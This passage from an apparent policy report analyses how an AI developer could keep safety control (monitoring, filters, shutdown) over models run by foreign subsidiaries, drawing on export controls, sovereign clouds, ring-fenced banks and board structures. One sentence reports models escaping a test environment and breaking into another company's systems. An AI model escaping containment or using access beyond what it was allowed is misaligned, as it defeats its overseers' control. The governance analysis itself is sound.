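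No host government is known to have ordered a local company to keep Fable running. If one had, the outcome would have depended largely on who could operate the machines. Anthropic could cut off a user in Paris by refusing to answer requests. To enforce such a directive at S's data centre, P would have to work without S's 40 local staff, because the directive would make it illegal for P to give them access to the model. The ban on transfers within a country would also forbid S to hand the weights to the host country's interior ministry, which might be demanding them.

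Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister, responded by warning that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that countries without a leading developer negotiate guarantees of access and make sure they can run models on their own soil. This is sensible advice for a host state, but it means that more governments will want a copy of the weights that P cannot switch off.

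### The current law on exporting weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a general US rule that required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download and made exceptions for certain companies and allied countries. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

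Once the department lifted the June directive, a developer again needed no special licence to send a powerful model's weights to most countries. The ordinary export rules still applied. They restrict American technology bound for embargoed countries, blacklisted companies, and certain weapons and military-intelligence uses. (Licences for the chips in a foreign data centre can carry conditions of their own.)

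The department can change a developer's legal position within hours. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the June order was probably an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence. The department had often sent such letters to chip companies that sold to China. P could therefore lawfully install a model in S's data centre on Monday and need a licence for it by Friday.

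### Manus and China's models

China has begun trying to keep its AI at home. In April 2026 its state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that Chinese founders had moved to Singapore. The authorities also investigated whether Manus and other start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A developer therefore can't count on escaping its original home government's control by moving its headquarters.

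Over the following months, officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to China's best models. Reuters' sources said the limits might cover both closed models and models with downloadable weights, and that leaking proprietary AI technology might become a national security offence. The talks had produced no rule by early July, and any limits might apply only to future models. China could not recall weights that people around the world have already downloaded.

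If Beijing adopts such limits, a Chinese developer with a data centre in the Gulf could face the same conflict as P. China would forbid the developer from sharing the weights, and the host state could demand them.

### Would an export ban protect S?

An export ban would give S's managers a respectable reason to refuse the ministry. They could say that handing over the weights is a crime in P's country, and a cautious official might not want a dispute with that country's government. Any of S's staff who are citizens of the home state, or want to travel there, would also have a personal reason to refuse.

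A host court need not accept this. The Dutch judge made Sensor deliver despite the American ban, and France requisitioned Dresser's compressors. Even American lawyers have conceded much of the point. Cogswell quotes a draft by the American Law Institute under which the United States may not forbid a foreign subsidiary to do what its host state requires. Judges often follow the Institute's summaries of the law.

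The threat of American penalties might still deter a host that needs American chips. It didn't deter France in 1982, although the penalties fell on French companies and France hardly needed the pipeline to survive. A government that wants a model for its security services might be at least as stubborn.

The pipeline dispute contains one encouraging example for P. The pipeline's turbines needed rotors made by General Electric. When the first American ban stopped further rotor shipments in December 1981, European manufacturers could finish only as many turbines as they already had rotors for. Perlow judged that this threatened to delay the project seriously, though not fatally. Dresser France, by contrast, had held the technology for its compressors since 1976, so the later ban could punish the company but not take the technology back.

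Weights that have never left the home state are like the undelivered rotors. A ban on exporting them would also help P resist commercial pressure, because P could refuse a customer who wants a local copy without accusing the host government of anything. Competitors from the same home state would have to refuse too.

However, a ban would let the home state make this decision, which might harm P's safety policy. HSF Kramer reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit military uses of its models. A home state could also give up the ban in a negotiation, as Reagan did with the pipeline sanctions less than a year after imposing them.

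Bans also encourage the targeted country to do without the supplier. In the 1960s the Kennedy administration pressed West Germany to cancel sales of wide steel pipe for an earlier Soviet pipeline. George Ball, then a senior American diplomat, recalled that the Soviet ambassador later thanked him for this because it had forced the Soviet Union to build its own pipe factories (quoted in Perlow).

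## Ring-fenced subsidiaries and sovereign clouds

A country that still needs a foreign supplier can ask it to protect the local business from interference by the supplier's home government. The usual way is to ring-fence the business, which means separating it legally, financially and operationally from the rest of the group. American cloud companies now sell ring-fenced services in Europe as "sovereign clouds", and the United States has made TikTok's Chinese owner ring-fence its American business.

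Ring-fenced subsidiaries and sovereign clouds protect the host country from the supplier's home government. They aren't designed for the AI developer's problem, which is protecting its subsidiary from an order by the host's own interior ministry.

### What British banks had to separate

The best-known ring-fence comes from British banking. In 2008 the government rescued RBS and Lloyds with public money, partly to protect millions of people's savings. RBS had lost heavily in investment banking, but the state could not let that business fail without endangering ordinary customers' accounts. A commission led by the economist John Vickers recommended separating everyday banking from investment banking. Parliament passed the rules in 2013, and banks had to comply from 2019. The Bank of England's *Banks in scope of ring-fencing as of 1 April 2025* (2025) lists five groups with ring-fenced banks: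 Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest (the renamed RBS) and Santander UK.

A ring-fenced bank takes deposits from households and small firms and handles their payments, while other companies in its group do most of the investment banking. It needs its own capital, so that losses elsewhere in the group don't use up the money that protects depositors, and it must deal with its sister companies on the same terms as with outside companies. Its computer systems and other services have to keep working if those sister companies fail. Barclays, for example, runs such services from a separate company that supplies both the ring-fenced bank and the rest of the group. The bank's board must also be able to make decisions independently of the rest of the group.

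Ring-fencing is meant to keep everyday banking services running without interruption if a group's investment bank fails. The parent still owns the ring-fenced bank and collects dividends if enough capital remains. Santander UK resembles S most closely because its parent is in Madrid. In a crisis, British regulators could stop the Spanish parent from taking money out of its British bank, even though it owns all of it.

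### Which way the fence faces

Ring-fencing in banking protects a subsidiary's depositors from losses elsewhere in the group. When the subsidiary runs an AI model, the host state and the parent company disagree about whether the danger is inside the subsidiary or outside it.

The host state fears that P's home government will order P to shut the model down or read customers' data. A judge in P's home country could order engineers there to use any login they have to S's data centre. So the host wants to remove those logins, have local people run the machines, and make sure the system keeps running if someone cuts its connection abroad.

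P's safety team needs the same logins to see whether customers are misusing the model, to update a filter and to stop the model in an emergency. Once the logins are gone, the interior ministry can order S's staff to remove the filter, and P may not notice the change or be able to reverse it.

P would prefer the reverse arrangement, in which P's engineers can access the weights and controls but S's staff cannot. The host state would see this as a foreign company keeping the power to shut the model down.

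Some separation helps P, whether the ring-fence is meant to keep P out of S or S out of P. If S has its own accounts, passwords and networks, a ministry that takes over S gets only what S has, and can't use a seized laptop to enter P's systems at home. Financial separation is less dependable. Brazil's Supreme Court, for example, made Starlink pay fines owed by X, a separate company.

### TikTok's American joint venture

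TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese, so China is the home state and the United States is the host. American officials feared that Chinese intelligence agencies could get American users' data from ByteDance, or that the Chinese government could use TikTok's recommendation algorithm to meddle in American politics. TikTok denied both accusations.

In 2023, ByteDance proposed ring-fencing its American business instead of selling it. Under the plan, called Project Texas, it would have stored American users' data in the United States with the software company Oracle, set up an independent board and let US officials examine its code (Gordon, 2026, *Why China's ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*). Congress was not satisfied, and in 2024 it passed a law that made ByteDance choose between selling the American business and a ban.

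The result, in January 2026, was the TikTok USDS Joint Venture. It does much of what Project Texas would have done, but ByteDance owns only 19.9% of it. The founding announcement from the American investment firm Silver Lake, *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*, lists three managing investors with 15% each: Silver Lake itself, Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX. Eight smaller investors share the remaining 35.1%.

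Americans hold a majority of the seven board seats. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, has one seat, and most of the others belong to people from the investors. An MGX executive sits on the board's security committee, which is slightly odd for a fence against foreign influence. (MGX's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoun, who also controls G42.)

The venture retrains, tests and updates the recommendation algorithm on American users' data in Oracle's cloud. It continuously reviews the apps' source code with Oracle's help and decides what users may post. ByteDance still owns the underlying algorithm and licenses it to the venture to adapt, which avoided a sale that would have needed Beijing's approval. Gordon cites a Bloomberg report that the venture may pay up to half its American profits for the licence. TikTok's global business keeps online shopping, advertising and marketing, and manages how the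 American app connects with TikTok elsewhere.

ByteDance kept much of the income and gave up most of the control. If the algorithm were one of P's models, P would supply the original weights, but the venture would retrain them, set the safeguards, monitor the users and run the machines. P might be able to end the licence, but nobody has published the terms of ByteDance's licence, and an American court would have to enforce them against a company that the US government helped to create.

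The venture faced a dispute over moderation within days. During protests in Minnesota against immigration enforcement, users accused it of suppressing posts critical of President Trump. It blamed a power cut at a data centre. California's governor said his office had confirmed instances of suppression and asked for an investigation. There is no public evidence that anyone in government ordered the suppression. Gordon points out that this is now the new owners' problem and that ByteDance may be glad to be rid of it. A parent company with a safety policy could not be so relaxed, because it could not check which explanation was true.

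### Amazon's cloud in Brandenburg

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, opened its European Sovereign Cloud in the German state of Brandenburg on 15 January 2026. Amazon owns it and plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in it, but advertises "zero operational control outside of EU borders" (Amazon, 2026).

AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes four German companies. A holding company, AWS European Sovereign Cloud GmbH, owns the other three. One of these employs the operating staff, one owns the data centres, and one holds the certificates that prove the service's identity. Customers in the EU sign their contracts with an older Amazon company in Luxembourg.

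Only EU residents or citizens who work in the EU for an employer registered there may operate the service. AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. In the addendum to its customer contracts, AWS (2025) promises that employees outside the EU have no technical means of accessing customers' content. Terms of employment require staff inside the EU to follow EU and national law.

Two managing directors lead the holding company. One of them, Stefan Hoechbauer, also runs AWS's sales in Germany and central Europe. The company has an advisory board of five EU citizens, three of them Amazon employees, who have a legal duty to serve the interests of the sovereign cloud. The board has little formal power over daily operations. According to AWS's pre-launch *Design approach*, it receives briefings and gives the managing directors its opinion.

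The holding company's articles of association matter more, because the company is a GmbH and Amazon could otherwise instruct the managing directors to switch everything off. AWS says the articles give the managing directors and the advisory board additional rights, and it promises customers twelve months' notice before any material change to them. It can skip the notice if the advisory board unanimously agrees that the change is harmless. Each of the two independent members can therefore veto a quick change, but Amazon could still make it a year later.

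AWS can also skip the notice if the change is necessary to comply with applicable law. Several other promises in the addendum have similar exceptions:

- AWS keeps customers' content in the EU, unless a "valid and binding order of a governmental body" requires it to move the content.
- AWS contests demands for content that conflict with EU law, but if it loses, it hands over the minimum necessary.
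- AWS gives twelve months' notice before closing the region, unless it has to close it to comply with the law. It then gives whatever notice is practicable.

The wording on government orders doesn't exclude American ones. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records an AWS representative telling French deputies under oath, at a hearing in May 2026, that the company could end the service only with twelve months' notice. The contract gives customers less protection than this testimony suggests.

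The region is also technically separate, independently of these clauses. AWS designed it to run indefinitely without any outside connection, with its own billing, accounts and identity systems. Its European staff have a copy of the source code. Another AWS representative testified that these staff can see, install and maintain all of the code, and that the articles provide for this. If the US government ordered Amazon to close the region, Amazon would probably have to persuade people in Brandenburg to do it, and they would have to consider German law.

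This design makes sense for a German hospital. But if S's model ran there under the same rules, it would keep answering after P cut the connection, and competent local staff would maintain it. A German ministry could effectively direct its orders to those staff, because their contracts oblige them to follow German law. AWS's global teams still write new versions of the software and receive some operating data, such as system performance measures, but P couldn't learn from such data what customers were doing with the model.

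### Microsoft's promises to Europe

Microsoft kept its existing European data centres connected to the rest of the company but changed how they are governed. In April 2025, it announced that a board consisting only of European nationals would oversee them under European law. The arrangement took effect on 26 June. According to Microsoft's overview for customers, the board's members are employees of Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, which owns Microsoft's European data-centre businesses. Microsoft owns the Irish company, so the board's members ultimately work for the parent.

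Microsoft has also promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Since September 2025, this promise has been a term in its contracts with European governments and the European Commission, and Microsoft says it binds the parent company and every subsidiary. Ordinary companies don't get the same term, and Microsoft doesn't promise to disobey the order if it loses the case.

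Microsoft said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland, and give European partners the legal right to use them, in case a non-European government stopped it from serving European public bodies. Those bodies could then move to a service run by one of the partners, Delos Cloud, a subsidiary of the German software company SAP. Moving a whole ministry's systems during a crisis would be hard, and the partners would have to maintain a huge amount of software they didn't write.

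*One year on*, a progress report by two Microsoft executives (Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, 2026), describes a control called Data Guardian. American engineers can still log in to the European systems, but staff who live in Europe approve and monitor each remote session, and the system records it in a log that is hard to alter secretly. P could accept a similar control, because its safety engineers could still inspect the model and the host could see what they did. However, the interior ministry could tell the local staff to refuse access.

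Microsoft's lawyers have openly acknowledged the limits of its promises. On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry questioned Anton Carniaux, the head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, about data from schools, town halls and other public bodies that buy through a central purchasing agency, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. Asked whether he could guarantee that the data would never go to American authorities without French consent, he replied under oath, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, in the translation by All About Industries.

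The risk so far seems small. Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that the company had never given a foreign authority data from a French public-sector customer, and mentioned one case in three years involving a private company. But when deputies repeatedly asked her whether Microsoft would have to comply after losing every appeal, she didn't answer yes or no.

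An AI developer should be careful about copying the promise to contest every suspension. The promise covers orders from "any government", so it could oblige P to go to court against a safety agency that had found a real danger in the model. It would also help little against an order like the US directive of June 2026, which gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

### Clouds that a local partner runs

France's S3NS is a partner-operated cloud. It uses Google's technology, but the French defence company Thales controls it. Google owns 5% and has an observer on the board who cannot vote or veto decisions.

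Google's public affairs director for cloud, Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes, told the Assemblée nationale that Google puts each software update on a secure server that serves as a quarantine zone. Thales examines it and alone decides whether and when to install it, even if it repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. Google doesn't know what happens after delivery. He said, roughly, "We have no right to enter, or even to ring the bell." Thales can read Google's code and has added security layers that Google cannot reach.

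S3NS has held SecNumCloud, the French government's strictest security approval for cloud services, since December 2025. In May 2026, Google expected S3NS to add Google's AI services before the end of the year, so this arrangement may soon apply to AI models as well as storage and databases. The published testimony doesn't cover which models S3NS would get or who would hold their weights. If Thales received the weights on the same terms as the other software, Google could send a safer version of a model but couldn't make Thales install it or delete the old one.

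Google could stop sending updates, but the model would keep working, and Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for twelve months if that happens. It is less clear how long the service would remain safe. Microsoft's technology director in France thought an unpatched system would take six months or more to become seriously risky, while the inquiry's rapporteur cited an estimate from France's cybersecurity agency that attackers exploit a new flaw within five days on average.

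The oldest large example is in China, where a Chinese company, 21Vianet, has operated Microsoft's Azure cloud and Office services since 2014 because Chinese law restricts foreign companies from running such services themselves. The Chinese version is physically separate from Microsoft's global cloud. Microsoft licenses the software and supplies updates and expert help, while 21Vianet runs the machines, deals with customers and controls access to their data. A Chinese agency that wants something from the system can go to 21Vianet and its Chinese staff without Microsoft finding out.

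Microsoft seems to have kept the weights of OpenAI's models out of its ring-fenced cloud in China, although its other cloud software ran there. In 2024 it said that eligible customers in China could use the models from data centres outside the country.

The arrangements differ most in who can act without asking anyone else:

| Service | Who installs updates | Who can inspect the running system | Who can stop it |
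|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok in the United States | The joint venture, which also retrains the algorithm | The joint venture and Oracle | The joint venture |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | AWS's European staff, using software from global teams | AWS's European staff | AWS's European staff; Amazon only through them |
| Microsoft's own European cloud | Microsoft | Microsoft, with European approval for remote access | Microsoft, after contesting any government order |
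| S3NS | Thales, from Google's deliveries | Thales | Thales |
| Microsoft services in China | 21Vianet, with Microsoft's help | 21Vianet | 21Vianet |

In all five cases the host state can also stop the service by going to the building.

### Does ownership decide in the end?

Host governments have a strong case for ring-fencing, and recent events have strengthened it. Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's cybersecurity agency, argued at the launch of Amazon's cloud that Europe should build up its own industry and meanwhile adapt foreign products so that it can use them independently. For cloud services, she said, this requires a European version with separate technology and a separate organisation. Her agency contributed to the design and Amazon published her remarks, but she also said the agency would watch closely whether the protections worked. A French Senate inquiry concluded in 2025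 that the state had failed to protect public data from the technology giants.

Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court who lives in Europe, is under American sanctions that France opposed. Philippe Latombe, who chaired the deputies' inquiry, asked Google's representative whether Guillou could open a Gmail account, even for private use. Because of the sanctions, Guillou could not use even this ordinary service.

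Critics reply that ring-fencing a subsidiary doesn't help much if the home state can still give its owner orders. Latombe asked AWS for written details to rule out what he called "souverain-washing". He wanted to know whether its contracts provided for nationalising the data centres if the United States ordered a shutdown. In *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*, Kelly reports similar doubts about whether American companies' new services are truly sovereign.

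Two governments have in effect sided with the critics. The United States rejected Project Texas, which was almost the same as the later joint venture except in its ownership. France's SecNumCloud rules limit foreign shareholdings, and Google accepted that it could never qualify directly because it is an American company with American capital.

But the critics put too much weight on ownership. Thales still needs Google's updates for S3NS, even though it controls the company. Amazon owns the cloud in Brandenburg but may be unable to shut it down against the staff's wishes. Outsiders can't be sure, because the service is less than a year old and no American order has tested the ring-fence.

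P owns all of S, but that doesn't guarantee it will keep control if the host intervenes. Carlsberg and Wingtech both lost control of companies they owned. A government that can punish an owner can use that power to influence the subsidiary. The host has a different advantage because the staff and machines are on its territory, and sovereign clouds increase that advantage.

### What P would have to keep outside

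P can safely let S have its own money, sales staff and contracts, and store customers' conversations locally with encryption keys that P doesn't hold. Local staff can also have a switch that turns the model off. If the host's safety agency has the model turned off, P loses revenue but its safety policy stays intact.

Training and the master copies of the weights have to stay in P's home country. P also has to decide which models it sends, and that decision is hard to reverse because once a partner controls installation, as at S3NS, the supplier can offer a better version but can't withdraw a worse one. If P discovers that a model is good at helping people make weapons, a twelve-month notice period or a promise of indefinite operation would oblige P to keep it available for a year or longer. P should therefore not promise either for its most capable models.

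Changes that weaken a safeguard should need the parent's approval. That requirement has to be enforced by technical means, because the subsidiary's staff must obey a ministry that orders them to ignore a contract. The subsidiary could decide on its own to add safeguards, but it isn't always clear what counts as one. A new filter can block bomb recipes or news about a protest, and the parent may want to know which before it agrees.

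Monitoring is the hardest safety control to reconcile with a sovereign cloud, because the host has good reasons to keep citizens' conversations in the country. S's staff could read suspicious conversations locally and send P only a count and a category, such as twelve attempts to identify anonymous authors. But the ministry could order them to report zero. Supervised visits by P's engineers, modeled on Data Guardian, would make false reports riskier, and P could treat a refused visit as a warning.

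P also needs a way to stop the model that doesn't depend on anyone inside the ring fence. This is the hardest request for a host to accept, because P's home government could order P to stop the model. P can promise to stop it only for safety reasons and to contest any other order to stop it in court, but after the Anthropic directive a host would be naive to rely on that promise alone.

Using more than one model would solve part of the host's problem. P could serve its newest model from home, or from machines it can stop, and let S run an older model locally that P has judged safe to lose control of. The hospital could then fall back on the older model if P or its government cut off the newer one. Microsoft's arrangement with Delos also provides a fallback, but P's would already be running. The interior ministry would get a permanent copy of the older model, so P would have to assess honestly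 what that model could do once someone removed its safeguards.

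## Mirror boards, proxy boards and trusts

The interior ministry's letter goes to S, and S's board of directors has to decide how to answer it. P chooses that board when it sets up S, subject to the host state's rules about who may serve. The choice determines who votes on the order and whom the host can punish or replace if it dislikes the result.

P would probably prefer a mirror board, also called a common board, which has the same or nearly the same members as the parent's board. The host might prefer a proxy board, on which approved citizens of the host state exercise the foreign owner's voting rights. Ordinary practice is closer to a mirror board. Most subsidiary boards consist of senior managers from the parent or a sister company, according to Sarabia, Olasker and Puri in *Leading-Edge Practices in Subsidiary Governance*, a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Davies.

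### NatWest's common board

NatWest, one of the five British groups with ring-fenced banks, uses the same directors for three of its ring-fenced companies. NatWest Group's *NatWest Holdings Limited* lists thirteen directors. Ten are the parent's entire board, including its chair, chief executive and chief financial officer. The other three serve only inside the ring-fence. NatWest calls them "double independent" because they are independent of management and the rest of the group. They check that the ring-fenced boards can make their own decisions, and they attend the parent's board meetings as observers.

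This fits badly with the published rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, requires at least half of a ring-fenced bank's directors, excluding the chair, to be independent non-executives. No more than a third may be directors or employees of group companies outside the ring-fence, and the chair may not chair any of those companies. At NatWest, more than three-quarters of the directors also sit on the parent's board, and the same person chairs both.

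The explanation is presumably an exemption. The PRA can waive or modify a rule that would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, as long as this doesn't harm the PRA's objectives. Financial Institutions News' *PRA reviews ring fencing rules* (2024) reported that the PRA had modified the governance rules for particular banks and might let such changes last longer. NatWest's three extra directors look like one condition of its exemption.

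The regulator is also wary of mirror boards for other large subsidiaries. The PRA's *Subsidiary boards* calls it generally undesirable for the parent's executives to hold a subsidiary's key posts, such as chair, chief executive or finance director. In a crisis, the parent may want to take money out of the subsidiary bank when the bank needs to keep it, and under a common board the same directors would have to represent both companies' interests.

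If a host state copied the one-third limit for AI companies, P's people could never outvote the others on S's board. An exception like NatWest's would suit P much better, because P's directors would keep their majority. Three people with no other tie to P would make sure the board considered S's own interests. These three would also hear P's board discuss its safety policy, which might reassure a host that suspects the policy is a cover for commercial or political aims.

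### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's two top boards overlap in a similar way. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, the company that develops and sells the models. After a reorganisation in October 2025 the Foundation held 26% of the Group's shares, but OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that special voting rights let it appoint all of the Group's directors and replace them at any time. Seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the Group's board, an overlap that OpenAI said would "avoid fragmented governance".

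The eighth, Zico Kolter, chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can require the Group to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. OpenAI confirmed these powers in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) it signed with the California Attorney General. In return, the state did not object to the reorganisation. On safety and security questions, the Group's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the cost to shareholders.

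Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, also wanted less overlap between the boards. It gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who did not serve on the Group's board (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment work, announced on 9 September 2026 that he was joining the Foundation's board (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). He attends the Group's board as a non-voting observer, so OpenAI met Delaware's condition seven weeks before the deadline.

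California's version is less clear, because it requires "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano doesn't count if "current" means already a director in October 2025, but he does if it means a director at the time of checking. The second reading is more sensible, because the condition is meant to give the nonprofit a second director without a seat on the company's board.

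The OpenAI Foundation also added two business leaders, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards in 2026. If nobody has left, nine of its eleven directors now sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a law professor quoted in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said of such directors that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The potential for profits might influence them strongly if defying a host state meant losing a large market.

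Kolter testified in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that nobody had pushed back. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the reorganisation, found no public evidence that the committee had any staff of its own. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The campaign could not establish whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures that led up to this. If the committee's part-time directors may not learn of trouble in the parent's own systems, they are unlikely to notice one altered filter in a data centre abroad.

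### How far the committee's powers reach

The memorandum gives the committee oversight of how the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates" develop and deploy models. It doesn't mention foreign subsidiaries, but a subsidiary that OpenAI wholly owns is a controlled affiliate on any ordinary reading, wherever it operates.

A site that a partner runs is different, because OpenAI doesn't control the partner. At Stargate UAE, the committee could forbid OpenAI to send a model and could probably tell OpenAI's own staff to withdraw one, but it has no authority over OpenAI's partners there, G42 and Oracle. When a partner operates the cloud, the committee's last effective decision may be whether to deliver the model.

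Even at a wholly owned subsidiary, the committee acts only through OpenAI's ordinary chain of command. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors, and the Group controls the companies below it. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to sell material assets, but the memorandum defines materiality relative to the whole group, so the forced sale of one foreign subsidiary might not qualify. Disputes about the memorandum go to a court in San Francisco, whose rulings would not bind a judge in Abu Dhabi.

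It is also unclear whether a foreign order would reach the committee. According to Stokel-Walker, OpenAI's safety framework normally leaves the chief executive or a delegate to decide whether a model is safe to release. The committee's approval right covers "safety and security", and Not For Private Gain criticizes OpenAI for never publishing what it thinks those words cover. An order to hand over weights would surely qualify, but a busy manager might see an order to loosen one filter in one country as a routine product change.

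A host state can't easily arrest the people on such a committee, but directors have other interests that a government can threaten. Vélez runs Nubank, the largest digital bank in Latin America. Brazil has made Starlink pay X's fines, though no government in the region appears to have a quarrel with OpenAI. A host might also have doubts about Christiano because he is an adviser at the US Commerce Department, which in June ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. The OpenAI Foundation says that in his government job he will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

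Anthropic separates the roles more. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, appoints four of the seven directors, and the founders control the vote on the other three. But Kevin Frazier, a law professor who discussed the arrangement with Stokel-Walker, had seen no explicit rule requiring the board to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The trust protects Anthropic's mission from its shareholders, but a host state could make demands of a local subsidiary without dealing with the trust.

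### American boards that shut out a foreign owner

The United States has decades of experience with the kind of board that a suspicious host government would want. A foreign-owned company that seeks classified American work must first convince the government that its owner cannot access the secrets or disrupt the work. About 400 firms, including the American operations of Rolls-Royce, BAE and Siemens, had agreements to this effect when Verstein studied them in *The Corporate Governance of National Security* (2018).

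A foreign owner that controls the company usually has to accept either a proxy agreement or a milder special security agreement. The agency that oversees them compares the two in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*:

| | Proxy agreement | Special security agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Three proxy holders, who alone may elect any other directors | Three outside directors, one or two of the company's own officers, and one or two people representing the owner |
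| Owner's say | A veto over selling the company's main assets, pledging its shares, merging it, dissolving it or filing for bankruptcy | The ordinary rights of an owner, with the outside directors watching how it uses them |
| Most secret information | Full access | May need a special government decision |
| Visits from the owner's staff | No routine business visits | Routine visits, with notice set by the security committee |

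Proxy holders and outside directors must be American citizens who live in the United States, hold a security clearance and have never worked with the company or its owner. The government must approve proxy holders. Verstein found that many people on these boards were former spies, military officers and law enforcement officials. A voting trust closely resembles a proxy agreement, but the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to such people.

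Under either agreement, a permanent security committee of the board, which excludes the owner's representatives, protects classified information. The company also writes a plan, subject to government approval, to separate its networks from the owner's and control emails, phone calls and video meetings between them. The company and its owner generally can't share a building, according to the rule on eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations.

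Officials meet the security committee at least once a year and receive a written report that must describe every breach, including accidental ones. In 2013 the agency, then called DSS, also told proxy holders and outside directors to make sure it was informed of any known attempt to violate the agreement. If the safeguards fail, the government can end the company's classified work by withdrawing its clearance, so it has strong leverage over the company without having to arrest anyone.

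Suppose the host state made S accept a proxy agreement. Three of the host's citizens would then vote, as proxy holders, on the interior ministry's letter. P could veto a sale of the data centre to a state company, but it could not close the data centre, because it could only refuse proposals that the proxy holders made. P would have no veto over loosening a filter or giving the ministry a login.

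A special security agreement would at least leave P one or two people on S's board. They could argue against obeying the letter, but they would be outvoted, and the host could send the matter to the security committee without their knowledge. TikTok's chief executive is similarly isolated on the board of its American venture.

An American developer would have trouble calling such a demand unreasonable. The United States has screened contractors for foreign control since the 1950s, and a proxy agreement lets a foreign-owned firm do classified work it would otherwise be barred from. The host could offer P the same bargain, letting it sell to hospitals and ministries in exchange for giving up its say over the board.

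How well these boards protect secrets is uncertain. Verstein judged the results mixed and the costs high, partly because the directors often have little business experience. However, he could see only part of the programme because the government refused to release even a list of the companies in it.

His history of the programme describes an earlier problem with replacing a board. During the Second World War, the American official in charge of enemy property took over General Dyestuff, a chemical company, and removed 80% of its directors, including its president, Ernst Halbach, whom he had judged to be "a cloak for the enemy". The company soon struggled under its new managers, so the official brought Halbach back as a consultant, who ended up earning more than the chief executive.

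A host that replaced S's board might likewise need someone who understood the business, which would give P a little bargaining power. But the host would need that person mainly to fix or retrain the model, since keeping the model running is easier.

### A veto through one share

A government can also control certain decisions without choosing the board if it holds a golden share. This share lets its holder veto those decisions, no matter how few ordinary shares the holder owns.

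When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, President Trump obtained a golden share that covers plant closures, among other things. That September, US Steel announced it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan within weeks, after the administration reportedly threatened to use the share.

The plant's workers had good reason to welcome this, and a host whose hospitals depended on S's model would have a similar reason. But a golden share in S could let the host veto the removal of a dangerous model without going to court or passing an emergency law. P should be more reluctant to accept a golden share than to accept a few local directors, whom it could still outvote.

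### The Philips trusts

Philips, the Dutch maker of lamps and radios, prepared for a German invasion while the Netherlands was still neutral. In 1939 it arranged two trusts, one for its businesses in the British Empire and one for its American businesses. In a trust, a trustee holds legal title to property for someone else's benefit. The Hartford National Bank and Trust Company, a Connecticut bank, was the trustee for the American businesses. The trusts would take effect if Germany occupied the Netherlands, which it did in May 1940. Philips also moved its legal seat to Curaçao, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, under a law that was only weeks old.

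The trusts kept the British and American businesses out of German control and gave the Allied governments less reason to confiscate them as enemy property. Most of the top managers escaped to England and then to the United States, where they helped run the parts of the group that remained free. Mullard, the group's British maker of radio valves, supplied the Allied forces throughout the war.

The trusts did not protect the factories in Eindhoven, where Philips had its headquarters. Germany appointed administrators there, and the factories produced radio valves and other equipment for the German forces. Frits Philips, the founder's son, had stayed behind to manage them, and the Germans imprisoned him for several months in 1943 after a strike. The managers in exile could not stop production. British bombers attacked the factories in December 1942 to try to stop it, and killed more than a hundred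 people in the town.

Philips's foreign subsidiaries needed protection because their parent had come under hostile control. P is in the opposite position, because S is the part of its group that the ministry can reach. If P put its shares in S into a trust in Connecticut, a host court could suspend the trustee's votes as easily as P's. A trustee in another country also couldn't switch off S's machines, just as the bank in Hartford couldn't stop the factories in Eindhoven.

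P can still learn from the Philips trusts how to contain the damage. Nobody in Eindhoven could sign away the American company under pressure, because the power to do so had already moved to Connecticut. P can likewise ensure that no one in the host state has authority over anything outside it. For example, S should not hold shares in P's businesses in neighbouring countries, the way Carlsberg's Russian company did. P could also require its engineers at home to ignore any instruction from a colleague whom the host has detained.

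A trust can also limit the owner's control, because a trustee independent enough to refuse an occupier's orders can refuse the owner's too. Philips did not regain full control of its American company until 1987.

### When a court suspends the directors

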